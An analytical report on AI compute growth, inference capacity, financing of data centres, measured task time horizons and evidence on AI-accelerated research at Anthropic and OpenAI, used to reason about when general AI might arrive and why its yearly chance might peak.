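When Astra came out, Huang also declared that "AGI has arrived". Brockman was less definite. He called general AI "almost this blurry thing" and said that Astra, the model before it or the one after it would cross most people's threshold. With algorithmic progress of 3× a year since 2020, Astra's training is equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. If Huang is right, the medians of all Cotra's anchors except the lowest were more than 100 times too high. But neither Huang nor Brockman offered a test for general AI, and both their companies profit from the belief that it is here.

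### Running the models

Developers use much of their non-training capacity for inference. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about equally between inference and research (including training), after giving research the larger share in 2024. Anthropic still spent most of its compute budget on research and training in 2025. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its customers, which may increase OpenAI's total by up to 25%.

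The speed of inference depends on how fast a chip can read its memory as well as how fast it does arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) illustrates this with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. The rack first processes all the tokens in the user's prompt at once, at a speed limited by its arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and for each token it must read the model's 500 gigabytes of parameters from memory. At 576 terabytes a second, each reading takes 0.87 milliseconds.

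One reading can serve many users at the same time. Suppose B users each submit a prompt of 8,000 tokens and receive an answer of 1,000 tokens. The total times are roughly

memory: 869 + 0.5B milliseconds

arithmetic: 1.5B milliseconds

The rack can access memory and do arithmetic at the same time, so the slower one determines the total time. With 100 users, memory access takes 919 milliseconds and arithmetic takes 150, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 80% of the time. Faster memory would reduce the total time, but doubling the speed of the arithmetic units would not. The two times become equal at about 870 users.

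Inference capacity can grow faster than peak arithmetic speed if new chips improve more in other ways. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read their memory, was growing 4.1× a year, while computing power was growing 3.4×. The gap is larger in its November index, at 4.6× against 2.6×. That index is for AI agents, which often work with long documents or histories and so read much more from memory.

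GPUs generate text much more slowly when prompts are long. After adjusting its calculation to match 111 real test runs, Epoch AI estimated that the Blackwell GPUs sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second from prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million from prompts of 128,000. It estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, growing about 10× a year. These demand figures are rough, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models in use are. GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, which suggests that GPUs were already in short supply.

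Inference capacity also limits how many copies of a general AI could work at once. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running frontier models at the same time. A general AI trained in 2027 could not immediately replace everyone who does intellectual work.

### Paying for it

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. Capacity is so scarce that Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from a competitor, SpaceXAI, for up to $15 billion a year.

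BloombergNEF's *AI data center build advances at full speed* (2026) forecasts that the 14 largest listed data centre operators will invest close to $750 billion in 2026, up from just under $450 billion in 2025. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that some of this money pays for leases and power contracts for future capacity rather than chips. In the first quarter of 2026, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP, double its earlier share.

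Owners have to spend most of this money before a site earns anything. A typical 1 GW data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, but only $0.9 billion a year to operate. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in, in the third quarter of 2026. Once spending exceeds that cash, companies have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building.

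Borrowing has been possible on a large scale so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. The largest deal works as follows:

1. Investors commit $34.5 billion to a company set up for this purpose.
2. That company buys more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
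3. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom covers most of the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt.

Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom supports, but demanded 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it does not. The unsupported debt is also repaid last, so Broadcom's support explains only some of the difference.

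Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The deal supports this for 2026, but it is weaker evidence for later years because 87% of the money depends on a guarantee from Broadcom, the chip supplier. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom would lose chip sales just as it had to pay for its customer's default. Broadcom and its partners want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 GW by 2028, which would require roughly $700 billion at the first deal's price.

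Suitable sites also take time to secure, even with enough money. The remaining $15.2 billion of Anthropic's debt pays for five data centres, which depend on developers that already controlled land with large power connections and permits. Working with several developers let Anthropic build in different places at once, instead of waiting for one company to prepare every site.

The leading developers have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, while the world's total tripled. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 20% of the capacity in operation at the end of that year. If they kept growing at 4× a year and the world at 3×, their share would reach 40% in about two and a half years and over 80% in five. After that they could not grow much faster than chip production. To sustain growth of 4× a year, the whole industry would then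 have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

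## 2025 and 2026: whether slower compute growth would delay general AI

If money, electricity or chips run short, compute will grow more slowly than it has. Whether this would delay general AI depends on how researchers find better algorithms. If they do it mainly by running experiments, a shortage of compute would slow algorithmic progress too. If they do it mainly by thinking and writing code, AI systems that do this work could maintain or even speed up progress with the same chips.

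Participants in the debate mostly measure progress by time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a person two hours. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3× a year. If that continued and held for real-world work, AI would automate many software tasks that take a person a month within five years. Software is only one kind of intellectual work, so an AI that could do this might still fall short of general AI.

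### Why time horizons might follow compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two equations. The first describes what a model can do:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the multiplier from better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

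dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute a developer spends on experiments. A higher λ means extra experiments help more, and a higher β means new ideas more quickly become harder to find. Researchers don't appear in the equation because it models compute as the only limit on research.

The result takes three steps. Here g(Y) means the growth rate of Y on a logarithmic scale, so halving g(Y) doubles the doubling time.

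1. The time horizon depends on the product of A and C, so g(Y) = ε × (g(C) + g(A)). The factor ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%.
2. Dividing the second equation by A shows that algorithms grow at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experiments raise this rate and harder ideas lower it, until the two effects balance at g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E). With compute growing as fast as it does now, this takes only months.
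3. If training and experiments each get a fixed share of research compute, both grow at the same rate g. Then g(Y) = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g.

Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so ε must have been constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of time horizons, which would then double every 14 months instead of every seven. In this model, compute is needed both for larger training runs and for the experiments that improve the algorithms.

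OpenAI's research compute and the time horizons of its models grew at nearly the same rate. Whitfill and colleagues also estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5× a year. With compute growing 3.3× a year, these figures imply that λ/β is about 1.05 and ε is about 0.49. Ten times as much training compute with the same algorithms would therefore make the time horizon about three times as long.

The historical trend can't show that experiments are the only input to algorithmic progress. The number of AI researchers also grew during those years, and steady growth in research labour could have produced the same steady improvement in algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues sketch a version of the model that includes labour, and get the same result as long as labour and compute slow down together. The two views differ over what happens if compute slows down but labour does not.

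### The test on Llama and Qwen

If ε is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for models that use the same algorithms. Models with other algorithms should lie on a parallel line. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models that each come in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, less carefully than METR usually does, and otherwise inferred time horizons from benchmark scores.

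A single slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well, with an R² (the share of the variation it explains within each model family and benchmark) of 0.906. But the trend flattened for the largest models, which would mean that extra compute helped less and less. This may be because Meta trained every Llama model on the same dataset, so the largest had little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore used Hoffmann's scaling law to calculate each model's loss, and replaced its actual compute with the smallest amount that could have achieved that loss. This raised the R² to 0.949.

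Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families and some of the flattening may be real. The test also addresses only the first equation. People who expect AI to speed up research with a fixed number of chips agree that larger training runs help when algorithms stay the same, so the result fits both views.

### A forecast with slower spending

Whitfill and colleagues estimated the effect of a slowdown using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported in the press. Under these projections, compute grows at about the old rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. In that case, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute stayed on trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

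The delay is longer at an 80% success rate because the 80% time horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so more of its growth falls in the slow period. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR measured a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes. The gap is a little over three doublings, which take about two years at the old pace and four at half that pace.

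The slowdown has not begun, so no result from 2026 can confirm or refute the predicted delay. The slowdown may also come later than OpenAI's plan implied, because rising revenue gives frontier AI companies more money for compute. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, published in May 2026, calculates that these companies' revenue (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2× in 2024 and 4.7× in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8× in early 2026.

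### AI researchers on a fixed number of chips

Whitfill and colleagues state that their model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves faster and faster without more hardware. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that this could well happen. They imagine AI systems that can replace any remote worker in AI research, and ask what follows if the number of chips stays fixed. In Davidson's 2023 model, AI also sped up AI research, but spending and the number of chips grew as well.

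Two forces pull in opposite directions. Better software gives a developer more or better AI researchers on the same chips, which speeds up research. But researchers find the easy improvements first, which slows it down. The second equation above can describe this contest if research labour replaces experimental compute as the input. When AI does all the research, labour rises in step with A, and algorithms grow at a rate proportional to

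A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

If λ/β is above one, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. For example, if β = 1, λ = 1.5 and software first doubles in efficiency in six months, the next doubling takes 4.2 months and the one after that takes three. With λ = 0.5, the doublings take 6, 8.5 and 12 months, so progress slows.

Eth and Davidson call this ratio the returns to software research. They estimate it by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort, measured by the number of human researchers, has grown. In image recognition, for example, the computation needed to run a program of a given accuracy fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, halving about every 15 months. Across several fields, software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, which puts the ratio above one. Eth and Davidson conclude that the first AI systems able to do all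 AI research might produce dramatically better ones within months.

The trouble with this estimate is that researchers also had more and more computing power for their experiments, and the comparison gives all the credit to the researchers. Suppose that algorithms improve 3.5× a year, compute grows 3.3× and, purely for illustration, the number of researchers grows 1.5×:

| What drives progress in algorithms | λ/β | Needed for acceleration on fixed chips |
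|---|---|---|
| Labour alone | 3.1 | 1 |
| Labour and compute equally | 1.6 | 2 |
| Compute alone | 1.05 | Impossible |

In the middle row, only half of the input can grow once the number of chips is fixed, so the ratio has to be twice as high. The same history therefore implies either runaway progress or none, depending on how much of the past progress came from experiments.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, as they have in the past, so a fixed number of chips can run more experiments. If the number of useful experiments rose in step with A, the middle row would need a ratio of only one, and 1.6 would be enough. This argument works if researchers can learn from small experiments what will help a large model. Otherwise, they will have too few chips to test their many ideas at full size.

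Training time is another obstacle they consider. A new generation of models can take months to train, however quickly researchers improve the method. Developers could use efficiency gains to shorten the runs, but that would leave less of the gain for increasing effective compute. If a method becomes four times as efficient, a developer can finish the same run in a quarter of the time, or train in half the time with twice the effective compute.

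### How fast algorithms improve

Whitfill and colleagues say their estimate of 3.5× a year agrees with a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on their theory and on the slope they measured in two families of models. The image-recognition figure is equivalent to only 1.7× a year. Over five years, 3.5× a year compounds to a factor of about 500, and 1.7× to about 15.

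Efficiency estimates also leave out some improvements. Eth and Davidson give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3.5 to hold informative conversations. Nobody knows how much extra computation would have made the original GPT-3.5 equally helpful.

Researchers also dispute how much of the gain depends on scale. For example, a new method might cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 12 in a run of 10^26 FLOP. A developer who adopted it while scaling up from the smaller run to the larger would record a twelvefold gain from algorithms, even though a factor of 4 came from the larger scale. That part of algorithmic progress would disappear if training runs stopped growing, so slower compute growth would slow AI progress more than a constant rate of 3.5× suggests.

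The parallel lines for Llama and Qwen are weak evidence against strong dependence on scale, because they suggest that the better algorithm keeps the same advantage at every size. However, both families are transformer models from 2024, so the comparison provides little evidence about bigger changes of method, such as the introduction of the transformer itself.

### Time horizons in 2026

Measured time horizons have grown much faster than the 2025 trend. The table's last column starts from GPT-4's four minutes and doubles every seven months. Most of the measurements come from the newsletter Understanding AI, but the one for Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

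| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Seven-month trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 1.2 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6.5 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 2.1 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | 2.6 hours |

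From o1 to Opus 4.6, the doubling time was 3.4 months. *METR Time Horizons* gives a similar figure of about 3.5 months for recent models, or tenfold growth a year. METR could give only a lower limit for Mythos Preview because it had too few tasks that were long enough.

Growth in compute doesn't explain the acceleration. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in 2025. Even if more efficient chips turned that into a fourfold rise in computing power, the doubling time in Whitfill's model would shorten only from seven months to six. But the faster trend isn't good evidence for AI-driven research either, since it began in 2024, when AI agents were still of little use to researchers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributes it to reasoning models. Developers train these models to work through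 a problem at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers.

That boost could be temporary. Reinforcement learning started with a small share of training compute, so developers could increase the compute they spent on it much faster than their total compute. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons* includes a scenario in which the doubling time returns to seven months by the end of 2026.

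The new measurements would nevertheless remove most of the four-year delay that Whitfill and colleagues calculated. A working month is about 167 hours, a little under four doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. Even at the old doubling rate, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in spring 2028, about when compute growth would slow under OpenAI's plan.

At 80% reliability, the time horizon is much further from one month than at 50%. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, puts the long-run doubling time at about 6.5 months, but the latest gains were small. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose by 83%, while the 80% horizon rose by only about 27%, from 55 to 70 minutes. If the 80% horizon doubled every seven months from there, it would reach one month in spring 2030. If compute growth halved at the start of 2028 and the horizon's growth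 slowed in proportion, it would reach one month in mid-2032.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR looked for direct signs of AI-driven progress inside a frontier developer in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

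The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the speed-up fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier Anthropic estimate was about 1.7, and that without unreleased models the data could be read as a single jump with Mythos instead of a lasting acceleration.

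METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR's conclusion about compute separates the two views more than any other finding of 2026, because in the main version of Whitfill's model, progress can't double unless compute growth doubles.

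If AI is responsible, it must be helping researchers a great deal. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the arithmetic. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

1. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If only algorithms speed up, they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3.
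2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments grows no faster, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the increase may need to be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12×, close to Cotra's result. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up and Cotra's calculation allows a wide range of values.

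*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes the assumption in step 2. When researchers become more productive, a company has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Tripling the pace with labour alone requires 7.4 times as much labour. If research compute rises by the same factor as labour, each only has to triple. Labour then accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below half.

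Tadepalli argues from Anthropic's incentives. Figures on how the company divided its compute over the year would be better evidence, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish such figures regularly.

The blogger Nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers an explanation for Anthropic's faster progress that doesn't involve AI assistance with research. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025, just as suddenly. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. If AI assistance were the cause, one might expect progress across the leading models to have sped up a second time, to four times the original pace, and it hasn't.

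METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic described the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview as "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". METR claims that AI now sustains the pace, whatever started it. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

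Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. The company said in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In a confidential version of that report, Anthropic called it plausible that the factor exceeded two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR has little financial reason to exaggerate. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models.

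### OpenAI's figures on automated research

OpenAI has published more data on how its researchers use AI, but less on whether its models improve faster as a result. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a person a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, but people had intervened in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little of the high-level planning.

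OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours without help, twice the share in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models. The heaviest users among the researchers had bills of up to $23,000 a day.

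These figures fit both views. They show that AI does much more research work than it did a year ago, but not how much that work improves models. Even if agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only 1.9 times as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck, and thinks compute may matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot, so the rise could be due to agents, compute or both.

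One episode gives some support to the view that a shortage of computing power limits AI research. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers quickly used about 85% of the freed computing power for other work. If a lack of ideas or labour had been holding research back, more of it would have gone unused. The new work may have been less valuable, though, and OpenAI did not report whether progress slowed.

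### What halving compute growth would do

The version of Whitfill's model that includes labour gives a rough idea of how much AI researchers could make up for slower compute growth. The table below keeps the earlier illustrative numbers, in which labour and compute matter equally and the number of researchers grew 1.5× a year before AI began to help, but halves the growth of compute for both training and experiments.

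| Research labour, human and AI combined | Doubling time of time horizons |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant, because compute is the only input | 14 months |
| Grows 1.5× a year, as before | 12 months |
| Grows 3.3× a year | 8.6 months |
| Grows 5.8× a year | 7 months, as before the slowdown |
| Grows 10× a year | 6 months |

If AI adds nothing to research labour, slower compute growth causes a similarly long delay in every version of the model. To cancel the delay, research labour has to grow almost sixfold every year. A single large increase is not enough, because ideas keep getting harder to find. If the human workforce keeps growing 1.5× a year, the uplift from AI has to grow about 3.9× a year. Taken at face value, the twelvefold uplift reported by Anthropic's staff equals 22 months of growth at that rate.

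## After 2030: how long growth could last

Growth in compute will slow by much more than half when budgets stop rising. The cost of training frontier models has grown 3.5× a year, and no industry can outgrow the economy indefinitely. If companies invested $1 trillion in AI in 2027 and doubled the amount every year, they would invest $16 trillion in 2031, over a tenth of the world's current annual output, and $128 trillion in 2034, roughly all of it.

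### The spending ceiling

Once AI takes as large a share of the economy as investors will allow, spending can grow only as fast as the economy, or about 3% a year. If price-performance improves 1.37× a year, training compute then grows by a factor of

1.03 × 1.37 ≈ 1.41 a year

At 1.41× a year, a tenfold increase takes 6.7 years (ln 10 / ln 1.41). At 4.5× a year, the middle of the recent range in Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, it takes a year and a half.

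The exact limit on spending has little effect on when growth slows. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that on current trends the cluster for the largest model of 2030 would cost about $200 billion, close to the 1% of US output at which Cotra capped spending. If investors were willing to go to 10%, spending that grows 3.5× a year would reach the higher limit less than two years later.

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, expects cost to start limiting growth between 2028 and 2030. The largest training systems were becoming 3.55× faster and 2.35× more expensive each year. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the first figure just about plausible, but the second plausible only if AI has become a transformative commercial success. Between 2022 and 2028, these systems would become about 2,000 times faster. If growth then slowed to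 1.4× a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years.

A commenter on the post thought this was too pessimistic and counted chips instead of dollars. If chip production grows 1.3× a year and chips improve 1.2× a year, compute grows 1.56× a year, and the same increase takes 17 years. Chip designers could support some of this growth by accepting lower profits. According to a calculation in a reply, removing their margins entirely would save less than three of the 22 years, and would work only once.

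Developers can also increase training compute by using a larger share of the world's AI chips for a single run, but this growth ends once a run uses all of them. *AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier run uses about 2.5% of installed capacity, so a run on every AI chip would be only 40 times larger. If training compute grows 4.5× a year and capacity grows 2.3×, a single run would need every chip after five and a half years.

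Growth may also slow well before spending reaches the ceiling. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will raise spending in steps and wait to see the returns on each. A developer can rent chips almost immediately, but a new data centre takes one to two years and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between the decision to invest and the result. If OpenAI's growth of 2.2× a year continued, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in about 2030, but the accumulated delays would push it to about 2035. These delays were not yet visible in OpenAI's budget in 2026, when the company planned to triple its spending on compute.

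Investors will keep funding AI only if customers gain enough from it to pay for it. Martens (2024), in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, estimates that productivity would have to grow 3% a year across advanced economies to sustain the rise in model costs until 2030. Published estimates of AI's contribution to productivity growth ranged from 0.5% to 10% a year, too wide a range to determine whether the spending was sustainable.

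### Factories and power

Chip factories could limit growth even if there is enough money to continue it. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026 by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that AI chips already take up about half of TSMC's most advanced production. Once AI chip output doubles again, it can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. Those factories need lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can make. From 2029, ASML might be able to support only 20% annual growth in chip production. With chips improving 30% a year, AI compute would then grow about 1.5× a year, close to the rate under the spending ceiling.

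A 2026 forecast for the scenario *Europe 2031*, which builds on Dean's work, also treats lithography as the main bottleneck. It predicts that growth in the world's AI compute will fall from 3.4× a year in the past to 2.2× now and 1.25× by 2031. Total compute would still rise more than tenfold, from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) likewise predicted that growth would start slowing about four years later.

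Electricity presents a similar problem. If AI chips keep selling at the current rate, 80,000 Hours expects them to use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so a further tenfold increase would take 40%.

These limits are less firm than the spending ceiling because more money can raise them. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so developers could pay two or three times the usual price for it. TSMC's capital spending over the past five years was only $150 billion, and an AI industry with trillions in revenue could finance much more, though the factories would still take years to build.

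### Why the yearly chance of general AI would peak

Suppose that nobody knows how much compute general AI needs, and that each tenfold increase has the same chance p of being the one that produces it, if the earlier ones did not. When compute grows by a factor g each year, a year contains log₁₀ g tenfold increases, so

chance in a given year = 1 − (1 − p)^(log₁₀ g)

The table uses p = 20% and an invented slowdown in two steps. The yearly chance assumes that general AI has not yet arrived.

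| Years | Growth in compute | Time to grow tenfold | Chance in each year | Total chance by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 4.5× | 1.5 years | 14% | 35% |
| 2030–2032 | 2.5× | 2.5 years | 8.5% | 51% |
| 2033–2042 | 1.41× | 6.7 years | 3.3% | 65% |
| 2043–2052 | 1.41× | 6.7 years | 3.3% | 75% |

The three years to 2029 add more to the total chance than the 20 years after 2032. If compute kept growing 4.5× a year, the total chance by the end of 2042 would be 90% instead of 65%.

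The peak comes from spreading the chance evenly over tenfold increases in compute. For someone sure that general AI needs between 10^31 and 10^33 FLOP, the shape would be different, and the slowdown would only delay the date. If the largest run of 2026 used 10^27 FLOP and compute followed the table, training runs would not reach 10^31 FLOP until 2038, and the yearly chance would be zero until then.

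80,000 Hours argues most directly that the yearly chance of general AI, which it defines as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people, will peak. It expects that chance to fall substantially if AI able to contribute to AI research has not arrived by about 2028–2032. It adds that the research workforce cannot keep growing at its recent pace either. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. If growth in both compute and the workforce slows, two years' progress might take five to seven years. 80,000 Hours very roughly gives a 40% chance to transformative AI within the next few years, 30% to a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% to everything else, and says these numbers can move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

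Other forecasts also imply a lower yearly chance in later years. In December 2025, AI Futures Project published one member's forecast for an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a leading developer's entire coding staff. It gave a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. That works out to about 11% a year between the first two dates and 3% a year afterwards. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), another member gave 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, or about 23% a year before 2030 and 13% a year after. Both milestones fall short of general AI.

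Slower compute growth explains only part of this decline. If a forecaster is unsure whether a problem is easy or hard, every year without success makes it more likely that the problem is hard, so the yearly chance of success falls even if compute grows at a constant rate. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project attributed the long tail to both the structure of the distribution and slower growth in compute and human labour.

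Another commenter on Nesov's post expected that if growth in compute slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not look much slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn to use their largest clusters.

### Algorithms, economic growth and missing ideas

Better algorithms could partly offset the slowdown. If they keep tripling the value of each operation every year, effective compute grows 13.5× a year before the slowdown and 4.2× after it. The number of tenfold increases per year then falls by 45%, compared with 77% for physical compute alone. But Whitfill and colleagues expect slower compute growth to slow algorithmic progress too. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, the number of tenfold increases in effective compute per year also falls by 77%.

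AI that does the research itself could remove the fall. But a July 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* finds that even then, limits on how much research can run in parallel could delay runaway progress.

AI could also raise the ceiling by making the economy grow faster. The most aggressive forecast of this kind comes from Epoch AI's economic model, GATE. According to *Announcing GATE*, investment in compute could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level when the model was announced, because investors anticipate the returns from automation. Epoch AI's own article on lead times calls the model's investment figures dubious. Even if they were right, spending that grows 3.5× a year would rise 50-fold in just over three years, so the extra investment would delay the ceiling only briefly unless the economy also grew faster.

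Suppose output doubles every two and a half years, the pace Cotra used to define transformative AI. Spending could then grow 1.32× a year without taking a larger share of output, and training compute could grow about 1.8× a year. A tenfold increase in training compute would take four years instead of nearly seven. But an economy growing that fast would probably already have AI close to general AI, so the faster growth would come too late to affect most forecasts of when general AI will arrive.

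Revenue strengthens this objection, because AI could pay for its own growth before it transforms the economy. 80,000 Hours estimates that frontier AI companies have revenue of about $100 billion a year, with growth of 5.5× in 2026. At that rate, revenue would reach $10 trillion in under three years. 80,000 Hours expects systems that earn this much to be close to general AI, so it would become clear at about the same time whether the technology can reach general AI and whether revenue can fund further growth.

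The table also assumes that a lack of compute is what holds back general AI. *AI in 2030* says that compute trends cannot predict when general AI will arrive, because nobody knows how much more scaling it needs or whether it also needs new methods. The 2025 study gave proving a substantial new theorem without help as an example of a task on which scaling had brought little improvement. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. If general AI depends on an idea that researchers could find with existing hardware, its chance of arriving in a given year depends on the amount of research, and a decade of slower chip progress matters much less.

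### Landauer's bound and the efficiency of transistors

The limits so far come from economics and engineering. Physics also sets a minimum energy for some operations, as Rolf Landauer of IBM proposed in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least

E = k × T × ln 2

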